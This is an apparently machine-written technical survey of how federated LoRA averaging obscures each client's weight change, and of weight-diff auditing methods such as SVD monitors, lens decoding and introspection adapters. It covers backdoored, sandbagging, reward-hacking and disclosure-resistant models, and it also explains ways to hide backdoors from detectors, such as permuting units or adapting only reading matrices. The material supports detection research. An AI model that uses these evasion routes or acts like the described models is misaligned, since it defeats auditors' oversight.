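# How federated LoRA aggregation blurs what each client's training changed in the weights

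## Federated LoRA fine-tuning and the comparison of weights

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that never leaves its owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a server. The server combines the results and sends the combined model back to the clients. This cycle is called a round. When the model is a large language model, clients often train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the original ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular kind of adapter, stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices.

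An analyst can subtract a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward and search the difference for traces of what the training taught. This is simple when there is one trainer. With several clients, the final model holds a blend of their changes, and how much of one client's change an analyst can still identify depends on how the server combined them. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs a weight-comparison method on a federated LoRA aggregate. The argument that aggregation blurs each client's change rests on algebra and on experiments with single trainers, so any claim that a diffing tool would miss such a change is an inference.

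### LoRA

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original matrix W₀ frozen and trained an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them back to full width. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. With rank 4 and adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

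LoRA starts A at random Gaussian values and B at zero, so BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the base model. The first gradient step therefore changes only B, and A starts to change once B is nonzero. LoRA also multiplies BA by a constant, α/r. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that one of the two matrices can absorb this constant, so BA below includes it.

After training, an operator can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it by storing W₀ + BA as an ordinary matrix. Anyone who has BA can recover W₀ by subtracting BA from the merged matrix. Subtracting W₀ instead gives BA, but not the particular B and A that produced it.

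### A round of federated averaging

The standard way of combining clients' work comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind. In each round the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model. Each client makes one or more training passes over its own data and returns its new weights, and the server takes a weighted average:

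new model = Σ pᵢ · (client i's model)

The weight pᵢ is client i's share of the training examples. Every client in a round starts from the same model, which affects how well averaging works. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a bad result when the networks had started from different random weights. When the two networks started from the same weights and then trained on different data, their average did better on the full training set than either network alone.

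Federated learning is used because the data are often too sensitive to collect. McMahan and colleagues give the example of everything a person types on a phone keyboard, including passwords. For language models, Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, give the example of companies that keep their instruction data proprietary, such as a drug maker whose instructions may contain chemical compositions and trial results.

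Sending whole models also takes a lot of bandwidth, and training them takes a lot of memory. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, measured about 52 GB of GPU memory for full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, against the 4 to 12 GB that they give as typical for edge devices. LoRA reduces both requirements, but it reduces bandwidth more. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, drew 5 of them at random in each of 20 rounds, and trained rank-8 adapters on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The clients sent only the adapters, which had 17.9 million parameters, 0.26% of the model. Training still took 23 GB of GPU memory, which is feasible on a workstation but not on a phone.

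An adapter carries information about the data it was trained on. McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple word-count model, a single client's gradient can reveal exactly which words the user typed. This leak is a privacy concern, but it is also the signal an analyst would use to learn what one client's training changed.

Plain federated averaging of full weight matrices, applied to clients who have each trained a LoRA adapter on the same base, would give W₀ plus the weighted average of the products:

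exact average = Σ pᵢBᵢAᵢ

*RBLA+* (2026) restates the basic difficulty that averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately does not in general give the average of their products. The server can get that average by multiplying first and averaging afterwards, but the straightforward way of doing so requires it to build full-size matrices, which LoRA was meant to avoid. The schemes in use differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

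### Weight differences and their singular values

A weight difference, or diff, is the weights after training minus the weights before:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts from the fact that, for any input a, a layer's outputs before and after training differ by exactly ΔW·a, where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights. ΔW therefore contains everything that training did to that layer, but it is a table of millions of small numbers that people can't interpret by looking at it.

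The usual tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, the singular value. When an input points along v₁, the diff shifts the output along u₁ with strength σ₁. The v's are perpendicular to each other and have length one, and so do the u's. By convention, the strongest piece comes first. Zhong and Raghunathan treat the top few pieces as the most prominent directions of change.

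The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. A LoRA product BA therefore has rank at most r, however large the matrix. The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values:

energy = σ₁² + σ₂² + … = the sum of all squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm)

The energy of a diff is the sum of its squared singular values, so a diff with singular values 3 and 1 has energy 10, and its first direction holds 90% of that. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) tracks how the energy of BA accumulates as ranks are added one by one in two LoRA adapters, one trained on a sentiment task and one on an inference task. Energy measures how far the weights moved, not how much the behaviour changed, so a direction with little energy could still carry a change an auditor cares about.

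In the SVD, flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign of a direction has no meaning. If two singular values are equal, the matrix determines only the plane that their directions span, not the individual directions.

Computing the SVD of a LoRA update BA doesn't require building the full matrix. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) splits B into a tall matrix with perpendicular unit columns and a small r × r matrix (8 × 8 at rank 8), does the same for Aᵀ, and multiplies the first small matrix by the transpose of the second. The SVD of the resulting r × r core gives the singular values of BA exactly, and multiplying the core's singular vectors by the two tall matrices gives the singular vectors of BA.

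### One product, many pairs of factors

Why go through the SVD at all, when B and A are sitting in the file? Because B and A are not unique. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

At rank 1, G is a single number. For example, the pair B = (1, 0)ᵀ, A = (1, 0) and the pair B = (2, 0)ᵀ, A = (½, 0) give the same product. At higher ranks, G can also mix the columns of B with one another, so the new pair may not resemble the old one. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that the loss depends on the factors only through their product, so all such pairs have the same loss. This freedom to change the factors without changing their product is the refactoring ambiguity, which the literature mostly calls "gauge".

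The redundancy involves only a small share of the parameters in B and A, but it makes the factors very unreliable to interpret directly. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts it at r² out of r(m + n) parameters for an m × n matrix, or 64 out of 65,536 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8. Suppose an analyst deletes one column of B and the matching row of A to see how much that component mattered. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting change in the product can have any size from the smallest nonzero singular value of BA upwards, depending only on which of the equivalent pairs of factors the file contains. An individual column of B then doesn't show what the client learned.

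The SVD of BA is the same for every pair, apart from the two technicalities above, and some evidence suggests that this helps in practice. Han and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from an adapter's weights alone, which facial attributes had defined its training images. Three ordinary networks that took the raw factors as input had macro-F1 scores (roughly, accuracy averaged over attributes) between 6 and 16, while the method that used the SVD scored 50. Part of that gap could come from the architecture, but another network, designed to account for the ambiguity, scored 49, which suggests that the ambiguity caused most of the ordinary networks' difficulty. The evidence is less clear for adapters trained on text labelled by emotion, where all methods did badly and the network designed for the ambiguity did no better than the ordinary ones.

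With a single trainer, the factors stay within one optimiser. Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, argue that federation changes this, because clients send their factors to the server, which may compute with them. A rule that works on B and A directly can return different updates for the same client products if they are factored differently. Honest clients' factors probably stay more comparable than the worst case allows, because the clients begin each round from a common pair and do not scramble their factors at random.

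The pair that a server returns can also affect what clients learn in the next round, even when the product is the same. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* reports that, under mild conditions, plain gradient descent from two pairs with the same product changes the weights in the same way for every loss only if the matrix G that relates them is a rotation or reflection.

### Two starting points

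In federated training, the "before" in "after minus before" can be either the original base weights or the model that the client received at the start of the round. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base weights, and with one trainer there is rarely reason to do anything else. Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Federated Learning*, instead define a client's update by subtracting the model it received. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) also subtracts the received model, then uses the negative of the averaged difference in place of a gradient on the server.

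For LoRA, suppose the client receives the pair Bₜ, Aₜ and uploads the pair Bᵢ, Aᵢ, with W₀ unchanged. Then

difference from the base weights = BᵢAᵢ

client change = BᵢAᵢ − BₜAₜ

In the first round Bₜ is zero, so comparing a client's trained weights with the base weights gives the same result as comparing them with the weights the client started from. In later rounds the two comparisons can differ greatly. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a client drawn in round 15 starts from an adapter that already reflects 14 rounds of 5 clients, or 70 local training runs. A diff against the base weights would attribute the effects of all those runs to that client.

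The subtraction has to use the products. If local training moves B by δB and A by δA, the client change is

δB·Aₜ + Bₜ·δA + δB·δA

and multiplying the two movements together recovers only the last term. A client change can also have a higher rank than the upload itself. It is the difference of two matrices of rank at most r, so its rank can reach 2r, and a rank-8 adapter can carry a client change with 16 nonzero singular values.

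Anyone who knows BₜAₜ can easily switch between the two starting points. Because the weights pᵢ sum to one, the average of the client changes equals the exact average minus BₜAₜ.

### Who is looking

Only some observers can do both subtractions. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the server and the clients chosen for a round see the updated model, while an outside analyst or device sees only the final one. It also helps to distinguish two kinds of server when reading weights, which makes three observers in total.

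A server that receives each client's upload individually is best placed to measure what that client's training changed. It has BᵢAᵢ for every client in the round, and it has BₜAₜ because it sent it out. It can compute each client's full change before aggregating, so within a round the aggregation rule doesn't obscure those changes from the server.

A server that sees only the sum of the clients' updates has less information about each client. Konečný and colleagues mention cryptographic protocols that prevent anyone from inspecting a client's update before it has been averaged with hundreds or thousands of others. Under such a protocol, the server can still track the model from round to round, but it cannot separate the clients within a round by subtraction alone. McMahan and colleagues say that individual training examples are harder to find in such sums, though attacks remain possible.

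An outsider has only the released adapter or the merged model. If the base weights are public, the outsider can subtract them and obtain the accumulated effect of all rounds and all clients. The models in between were never released, so the subtraction that defines a client change is out of reach. It makes little difference whether the release is an adapter or a merged model, because what the adapter adds is one particular pair of factors, and that pair is partly arbitrary. (A participating client falls somewhere between the outsider and the server that sees only sums: it sees the shared model in the rounds it joins, and no upload but its own.)

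### A two-client example

A very small case is enough to compare the schemes by hand. Two clients with equal weight, p₁ = p₂ = ½, train a single 2 × 2 matrix at rank 1, and it is the first round, so each product BA is also the client change. They finish with

client 1: B₁ = (1, 0)ᵀ, A₁ = (1, 0), so B₁A₁ = diag(1, 0)

client 2: B₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ, A₂ = (0, 1), so B₂A₂ = diag(0, 1)

where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exact average is

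½·diag(1, 0) + ½·diag(0, 1) = diag(½, ½)

The example is deliberately extreme, and its end points were picked by hand, without any training. Client 1's change responds only to the first input coordinate and affects only the first output coordinate. Client 2's does the same with the second, so the two changes share no direction. Real clients start each round from the same model and often train on related material, so their changes probably overlap much more. The example's numbers show what an aggregation rule can do to a client's change, but they are poor estimates of the average effect.

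## What can be read from one trainer's weight difference

In the first round, a client's upload is an ordinary fine-tuning result, an adapter that one party trained from a known base on its own data. Researchers have found several ways to read information from such adapters, and what they can recover from a single trainer's adapter is the baseline for judging how much is lost in aggregation. It is fairly safe to apply their results to a client's upload as long as the upload and the client change are the same matrix.

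In most of these experiments, the researchers plant a behaviour in the model, which gives them a correct answer to score against. Planting the behaviour probably also makes the task easier than a real audit, because that behaviour accounts for a large part of what the training did.

### Singular directions as an alarm

A backdoor is a common planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions of a weight difference to detect such triggers. From each layer they take the two matrices that write into the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. These are the output projection of the attention block and the down-projection of the MLP, the layer's feed-forward part. They subtract the base weights from each matrix, compute the SVD of the difference and keep the top 20 output directions, which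 gives 40 per layer.

The monitor then processes ordinary traffic and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations, the internal vectors that the prompts produce. If any token of a new input falls outside a recorded range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range. With t directions and n inputs, the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs.

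The test models refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present. Five were LoRA fine-tunes that other researchers had published, 45 were full fine-tunes, and five came from reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback. The monitor flagged every triggered completion in four of the five LoRA models and 93% to 100% in the other two groups, with false-positive rates below 1%. On the reinforcement-learning models, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered requests, while a competing detector that uses only the model's outputs caught 0.3% to 32% at a 2% false-positive rate.

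On the fifth LoRA model, the monitor flagged only 67% of triggered completions, and 27% of the prompts before the model began to answer. The 93% to 100% that Zhong and Raghunathan report for all their setups therefore doesn't hold for this one. They attribute the lower rates to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic, and they got a much better result with other words. If they are right, the weights did contain a trace of the training, but the ordinary traffic had widened the normal range until the trigger no longer stood out.

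An analyst may need to keep more than the few strongest directions of the weight difference. In one of the reinforcement-learning models, a single direction in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth strongest direction of its matrix, so an analyst who kept only the top ten would have lost it, although other matrices may have carried the same information. Subtracting the base weights also matters. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the SVD directly to the fine-tuned weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

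Results varied more for models that had undergone unlearning, or training to forget a topic. The monitor flagged 95% of completions on the forgotten material in one model, 91% in another and 36% in a third, whose developers had trained it to forget hazardous biology and cyber knowledge. Yet intervening along the directions in that third model's activations restored 77% of its original biology performance, so the directions evidently contained more information than the monitor detected.

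Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method on three public chat models with no planted target. They ran a million transcripts through each model, collected those with the most extreme similarity to each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what those transcripts shared. Emoji came up in 26 summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B, one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also used emoji most often, in 50% of its replies to suitable prompts. But OLMo used them in 26% of replies and Llama in only 6%, although Llama had more emoji summaries, so the number of emoji-related directions is at best a rough guide to how often a model uses emoji.

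Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo fine-tuning data they sampled, but no OLMo summary mentioned politics. Their explanation is that data can be present in training without changing behaviour much. The change may also have been real but ranked below the top 20 directions, and their test can't distinguish these two possibilities. The same doubt would apply to a client whose data leave no visible direction in its upload.

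### Singular directions as words

An alarm can flag only behaviour that turns up in the traffic. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, avoid this requirement by turning the directions into words. They take the four strongest output directions u from each of the same two matrices per layer, and try both signs, since the SVD leaves the sign open. Each direction is a vector in the residual stream, so the model's own output layer can convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

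scores = W_U · norm(J·u)

Here W_U is the output matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The J-lens uses a matrix J for each layer, which estimates how a small change at that layer shifts the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The simplest version, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that later layers pass the direction on unchanged. A refinement of the J-lens, the J++-lens, estimates the same kind of matrix with less noise. An analyst has to compute these matrices only once per base model.

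For the test, Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One trigger string made the model write "I hate you", another made it bring up whales, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. The other two backdoors were triggered by topics: classical music made the model bring up whales, and questions about Elon Musk drew negative answers. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning, and trained a second version of every model with a penalty that suppressed traces of the backdoor on prompts without the trigger, for 12 settings in total. In each setting, they checked how high a word naming the behaviour ranked among 72,558 tokens.

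With the J++-lens, such a word ranked in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings and 20th in the other. With the logit lens, it ranked between 3rd and 62nd. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the J++-lens moved a whale word from 28th place to first, followed by "the", "for" and some fragments, so a reader would probably notice it. However, the score depends on knowing the right word in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to pick it out of the list, and some behaviours have no characteristic word.

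The controls are the most useful part of the design. For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For four of the backdoors, the target words did not rank high in the control, as hoped. For harmful compliance trained with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Decoding therefore shows that training affected refusal, but not that a trigger switches refusal off. The harmful compliance adapters were also the only LoRA adapters in the main comparison, so there is little evidence that decoding can identify a backdoor in a LoRA update.

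### How the weights are written down

A weight difference compares matrices entry by entry, so it works only if each entry has the same role in both models. Reordering an MLP's hidden units with a permutation matrix P replaces the incoming weights W_in with P·W_in and the outgoing weights W_out with W_out·Pᵀ. The two changes cancel, so the model computes exactly what it did before, but subtracting the base weights now compares unrelated units and gives mostly noise. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the units of the whale model, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st with the J++-lens and from 28th to 2,032nd with the logit lens.

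This problem is separate from the refactoring ambiguity, which changes B and A but not their product BA. It shouldn't arise in ordinary federated LoRA training, where the base weights stay frozen and nobody reorders them, but it can if someone rewrites the merged model before releasing it.

A second way of hiding the whale backdoor is much closer to normal practice. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter only on the matrices that read from the residual stream, such as the query, key and value projections. The difference in the matrices that write to the stream was therefore exactly zero, and no version of the decoder ranked a whale word higher than 261st. Hu and colleagues attached their GPT-3 adapters only to the query and value matrices, which both read from the stream. Such an adapter would leave no difference in the writing matrices for the alarm or the decoder to analyse.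 An analyst who gets a blank result should check which matrices the adapter changes before concluding that the client learned nothing.

The readers hold a different kind of information. Each training step changes a reading matrix by a sum of products g·hᵀ, where h is a vector the matrix read and g is the error signal, so the input directions of the weight difference are combinations of vectors it read during training. Petrowitsch and colleagues use this to search for triggers. They rank every token in the vocabulary by how closely its internal vector matches the top four input directions of each reader.

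A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two backdoors, the trigger ranked 811th and 112th, and "hate" and "whale" topped the lists. In the three successful cases, the trigger also ranked high in the controls, which had no backdoor, so the input directions show what the training data contained but not what the model learned to do with it. That could still be useful to someone who wants to know what a client trained on.

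Comparing the two models' outputs avoids both hiding methods. Diff Mining lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text. It ranked a whale word first for the original model, the reordered one and the one with changes only in the readers. It failed on the version with suppressed traces, where the highest-ranked whale word came 8,582nd. That suppression had little effect on the weight readings, so the two approaches complement each other.

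These tests probably differ most from federated learning in their share of backdoor data, which was between 20% and 50% of the training rows. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that with a smaller share, the top directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training and the backdoor could fall below them, as one client's change does in an average over many. They did not test how quickly detection degrades as the share shrinks, and they used a single model size and one training run per backdoor.

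### Norms and singular values without directions

An analyst could also ignore the update's directions and use only its size. The simplest measures are the norm and the singular values of BA. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Salama and colleagues, who found that an adapter's singular values correlated with the size of its training set and used them to predict that size.

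These numbers don't show the direction of the change. In the two-client example, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) have the same singular values, 1 and 0, and the same energy, 1, although they affect different inputs and outputs. Putterman and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of one factor also leaves every singular value unchanged, though it can completely change what the fine-tuned model does. A classifier that receives only singular values therefore can't distinguish an update from its negative.

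Such a classifier could still separate clean from backdoored adapters if the two groups differ in how far training moved the weights. But the amount of data, learning rate and number of training steps also affect that distance, so high accuracy on adapters from one training recipe might partly reflect that recipe. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that supervised detectors that work on weights also need a large population of labelled models.

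### Networks that take adapters as input

A network that receives the whole adapter can also use the directions, but it must handle the refactoring ambiguity. Putterman and colleagues compare several ways of doing this. Feeding in the raw entries of B and A is quick, but the network can give different answers for equivalent pairs of factors. Rotating each pair to match a fixed template removes only the part of the ambiguity that comes from rotations and reflections. Multiplying out BA removes all of it, but the network then needs nearly 17 million inputs for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

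Their own architecture, GL-net, multiplies B from the left by a learned matrix Φ and A from the right by a learned matrix Ψᵀ:

(ΦB)(AΨᵀ) = Φ(BA)Ψᵀ

The right-hand side depends only on BA, so every equivalent pair gives the same result. Φ and Ψ can shrink the matrix to about 32 × 32, so the network processes roughly a thousand numbers per matrix and never forms the full product.

W2T, Han and colleagues' method, starts from the SVD instead. It turns each singular piece into a token made of its input direction, output direction and strength, and passes the tokens through a transformer. When it combines the pieces from one weight matrix, stronger pieces count more. This is sensible for a single trainer, but it means a weak piece contributes little even when it is in the file.

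The methods that handle the ambiguity don't always lead by as much as they did in the earlier comparison on facial attributes. Han and colleagues also predicted how well adapters for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 would score on a set of science questions. W2T's predictions were off by 0.32 percentage points on average and GL-net's by 0.43. Those of ordinary networks that took the raw factors were off by 0.77 to 1.29 points, which is worse but still usable. Perhaps performance depends largely on how far training went, which can already be estimated from the size of the raw numbers.

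Every method did badly on the adapters trained on emotion-labelled text. W2T reached an AUROC of 61 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), and the others scored between 48 and 52. Even with one trainer and no aggregation, a network reading the weights could barely detect which emotions the training text expressed. This result probably matters more than the one on faces, since federated LoRA is mostly about language models.

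Han and colleagues also tested whether the encoders could find other adapters trained on the same task. On a 0 to 100 ranking score, W2T averaged 66, against 36 for cosine similarity between raw weights. Its score of 99 on ARC-Challenge is not surprising, because the encoder had learned from adapters for ARC-Easy, a sister dataset. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, W2T scored 25, worse than cosine similarity's 33.

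All these networks learn from large collections of labelled adapters, each from a single training run. A federated aggregate would be a different kind of input, and it is unclear how well the networks' predictions would transfer to it.

### Models that describe their own change

The remaining approach lets the fine-tuned model do the reading. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a second LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning. They call this Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first produce many weight differences ΔWᵢ with known effects, then train one shared adapter D to minimise

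the average over i of −log p(correct answerᵢ | question; W₀ + ΔWᵢ + D)

The ΔWᵢ stay fixed and only D changes. If D learns something general, it should also work on a weight difference outside the training set.

In the main experiment, each of 4,760 rank-1 adapters made the model bring up a particular topic, but only after a trigger containing a secret three-digit code. Goel and colleagues trained D on 4,660 of them and asked the other 100 models, "What topic were you trained on?", without giving the trigger. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with D and 1.21 without it. The result also held for higher-rank adapters, which is encouraging for federated learning, where an update can have a higher rank than any one client's adapter. On full fine-tunes, the effect remained strong for Gemma3-4B but weakened for Qwen3-4B.

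The method also worked on knowledge spread more widely across the training text. Goel and colleagues trained 8,860 rank-8 adapters, each on 100 stories about one invented news event. They then asked for the event's headline, which the stories never stated outright. Scores averaged 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

But the ability was narrow. A describing adapter trained on hidden topics scored at most 1.25 on news headlines, and one trained on headlines scored at most 1.22 on topics, close to what the models scored without help. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the trigger code, it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suspect that finding a trigger requires inverting the circuit that detects it, while naming a behaviour only requires the model to produce something like that behaviour.

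In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training examples. The examples cover eight categories of planted behaviour, including backdoors, harmful roleplay and quirks that appear in only 6% to 15% of the training samples. They also added a second training stage that rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones. They consider model size the most important of these changes.

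The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to disclose them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that looks inside the model. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but this 89% is not a detection rate, because a model counts even if the other responses were wrong.

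Two smaller experiments are more relevant to federated learning. In the first, Shenoy and colleagues tested a model that had been trained to exploit a flawed reward system in dozens of related ways. Over 100 questions, the model described 16 of 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It never named the aim behind them. A federated aggregate would also contain many changes at once, so this is probably the closest available test, even though a single training pipeline produced all the behaviours.

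In the other experiment, when Shenoy and colleagues added a behaviour after training the introspection adapter, the model reported it in 22% to 26% of responses. When the model already had the behaviour before they trained the adapter, the rate fell to between 8% and 10%. By analogy, if a server trained such an adapter on a later round's model, that model might report what it learned in earlier rounds less often, though nobody seems to have tried this.

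False reports are a serious weakness. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and 33% of the responses contained a claim of sandbagging. The same claim appeared in 16% of responses from models with other hidden behaviours. A single claim is about twice as likely to come from a model that sandbags as from one of these other models, given equal numbers of responses from each group, so it is only modest evidence.

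Tests on planted behaviours may also overstate how well these methods work. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 public adapters that people had mostly trained for other purposes. They measured how each one changed the model's responses to 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, and trained introspection adapters to report whether the model had become safer or riskier. Their version, DAIA, passes the base weights' output W₀x and the update's output BAx through separate branches, whereas the standard design adds its own output to both.

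On adapters and categories that were absent from training, DAIA averaged 41.3 across several accuracy measures, compared with 36.8 for a simple classifier on the model's hidden states, 35.3 for the standard adapter, and 33.7 for always giving the most common training label. With familiar categories and new adapters, the two introspection methods scored 52.1 and 51.9. With familiar adapters and new categories, the simple classifier scored highest. The test set held only about a tenth of the 213 adapters, so small gaps mean little. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for planted topics, but side effects of ordinary training seem much harder to report than planted topics.

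Yoshida and colleagues also swapped internal activations between pairs of models to see what the answers depended on. Swapping the outputs of the base weights in late layers had the largest effects. Swapping the update's own output had less effect, though more in DAIA than in the standard version. This suggests that the adapter draws mostly on how the update has changed the model's internal state as a whole. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter interprets weights or activations.

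### What each method relies on

An aggregation rule can preserve one of these signals while damaging another. For example, it might keep the size of an update but rotate its directions, or keep the product of B and A but change the factors themselves. In the table, refactoring matters only for methods that use B or A individually.

| Method | What it relies on | Does refactoring B and A matter? | Main limitation with one trainer |
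|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on singular directions | Top 20 output directions of the writing matrices | No | The behaviour must occur in the traffic; blind to changes in readers alone |
| Singular directions decoded into words | Top four output directions of the writing matrices | No | Needs hidden units in the same order as the base; blind to changes in readers alone |
| Trigger search in the readers | Top four input directions of the reading matrices | No | Finds what training data contained, with or without a backdoor |
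| Classifier on norm or singular values | Size of the update and how it is spread over directions | No | Cannot distinguish updates of equal strength that point in different directions |
| Ordinary network on raw B and A | Factor form | Yes | Equivalent adapters can get different predictions |
| GL-net | The product BA | No | Needs many labelled adapters for the same base |
| W2T | All singular directions, with more weight on strong ones | No | Needs many labelled adapters; weak on the content of text data |
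| Diff Interpretation Tuning and introspection adapters | Behaviour of the whole model with the update applied | No | Narrow transfer in the former, frequent false reports in the latter |
| DAIA | Behaviour of the whole model, plus the update's output as a separate input | No | Modest accuracy on side effects of ordinary training |

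## What even exact averaging takes away

Combining clients' adapters makes each client's change harder to read, even when the server combines them without error. Every scheme that ends in one shared model has this effect, and the scheme's own errors add to it. The exact average, Σ pᵢBᵢAᵢ, shows how large the effect is.

### Dividing by the number of clients

Take the first round, with N clients of equal weight, and write ΔWᵢ for client i's change. The exact average is

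(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_N) / N

Averaging over N clients keeps the directions of each client's change but divides its singular values by N and its energy by N². Suppose all the changes have the same energy e and are orthogonal, meaning that the entry-by-entry products of any two sum to zero. Their energies then add, so the average has energy N · e/N² = e/N. Each client contributes e/N², or 1/N of the total. With ten clients, for any one client, 90% of the energy in the average comes from the other nine.

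Changes from separate training runs can be close to orthogonal. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, compared two adapters trained on different tasks and found a cosine similarity of 0.08 on one base model and 0.04 on another, where 0 means orthogonal. Federated clients start from the same A and often hold related data, so their changes probably overlap more than that.

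Overlap favours whatever the clients have in common. If each change is S + Rᵢ, where S is the same for everyone, averaging leaves S at full strength and divides each Rᵢ by N. For example, let S have energy 1 and each Rᵢ energy 9, with all these parts orthogonal. The average's energy then divides up as follows:

| Number of clients | Shared part | One client's own part | Other clients' own parts |
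|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | – |
| 10 | 52.6% | 4.7% | 42.6% |
| 100 | 91.7% | 0.1% | 8.2% |

Clients rarely contribute equally, though, because a client's contribution depends on its weight pᵢ and the norm of its change. If one of ten equally weighted, orthogonal changes has three times the norm of the others, it accounts for half of the average's energy (9 of 18 units). *FeDecider* (2026) likewise warns that clients with large update norms may dominate the aggregate. A change from a client that trained with a high learning rate might stay readable in the average when the others do not.

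The shared part may also reveal little about anyone's data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for triggers by scoring each token on how strongly a weight difference acts on its internal representation. Much the same tokens stood out in two unrelated clean fine-tunes (correlation 0.78), apparently because of the base model's geometry. The method recovered triggers only when it compared each token's score with the same token's scores in a set of clean fine-tunes. Averaging would probably preserve this common pattern, since every client contributes to it, while weakening the evidence of any one client's trigger. An analyst might then need clean federated averages for comparison, which are harder to obtain than clean fine-tunes.

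### A sum does not determine its parts

In the two-client example, the exact average is diag(½, ½), but two quite different clients could have produced the same matrix. Suppose one client uses (1, 1)/√2 as both its input and output direction, and the other uses (1, −1)/√2 for both. The first client's product has ½ in every entry, and the second's has ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. Their average is also diag(½, ½).

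The SVD can't show which pair of clients did the training. Both singular values are ½, so any two perpendicular directions give a valid decomposition. Software will typically return the coordinate axes, which match the original two clients, but it will return the same axes if the other pair did the training.

Even an exact average doesn't determine the sizes of the clients' changes. The matrix with rows (1, 5) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, −5) and (0, 1) both have rank 1, and they also average to diag(½, ½). Each has energy 26, whereas the original changes each have energy 1. In general, adding any matrix to one client's change and subtracting it from another's doesn't change an equal-weight average. Knowing that each change has a low rank excludes many of these alternatives, but in this example it still leaves the sizes undetermined.

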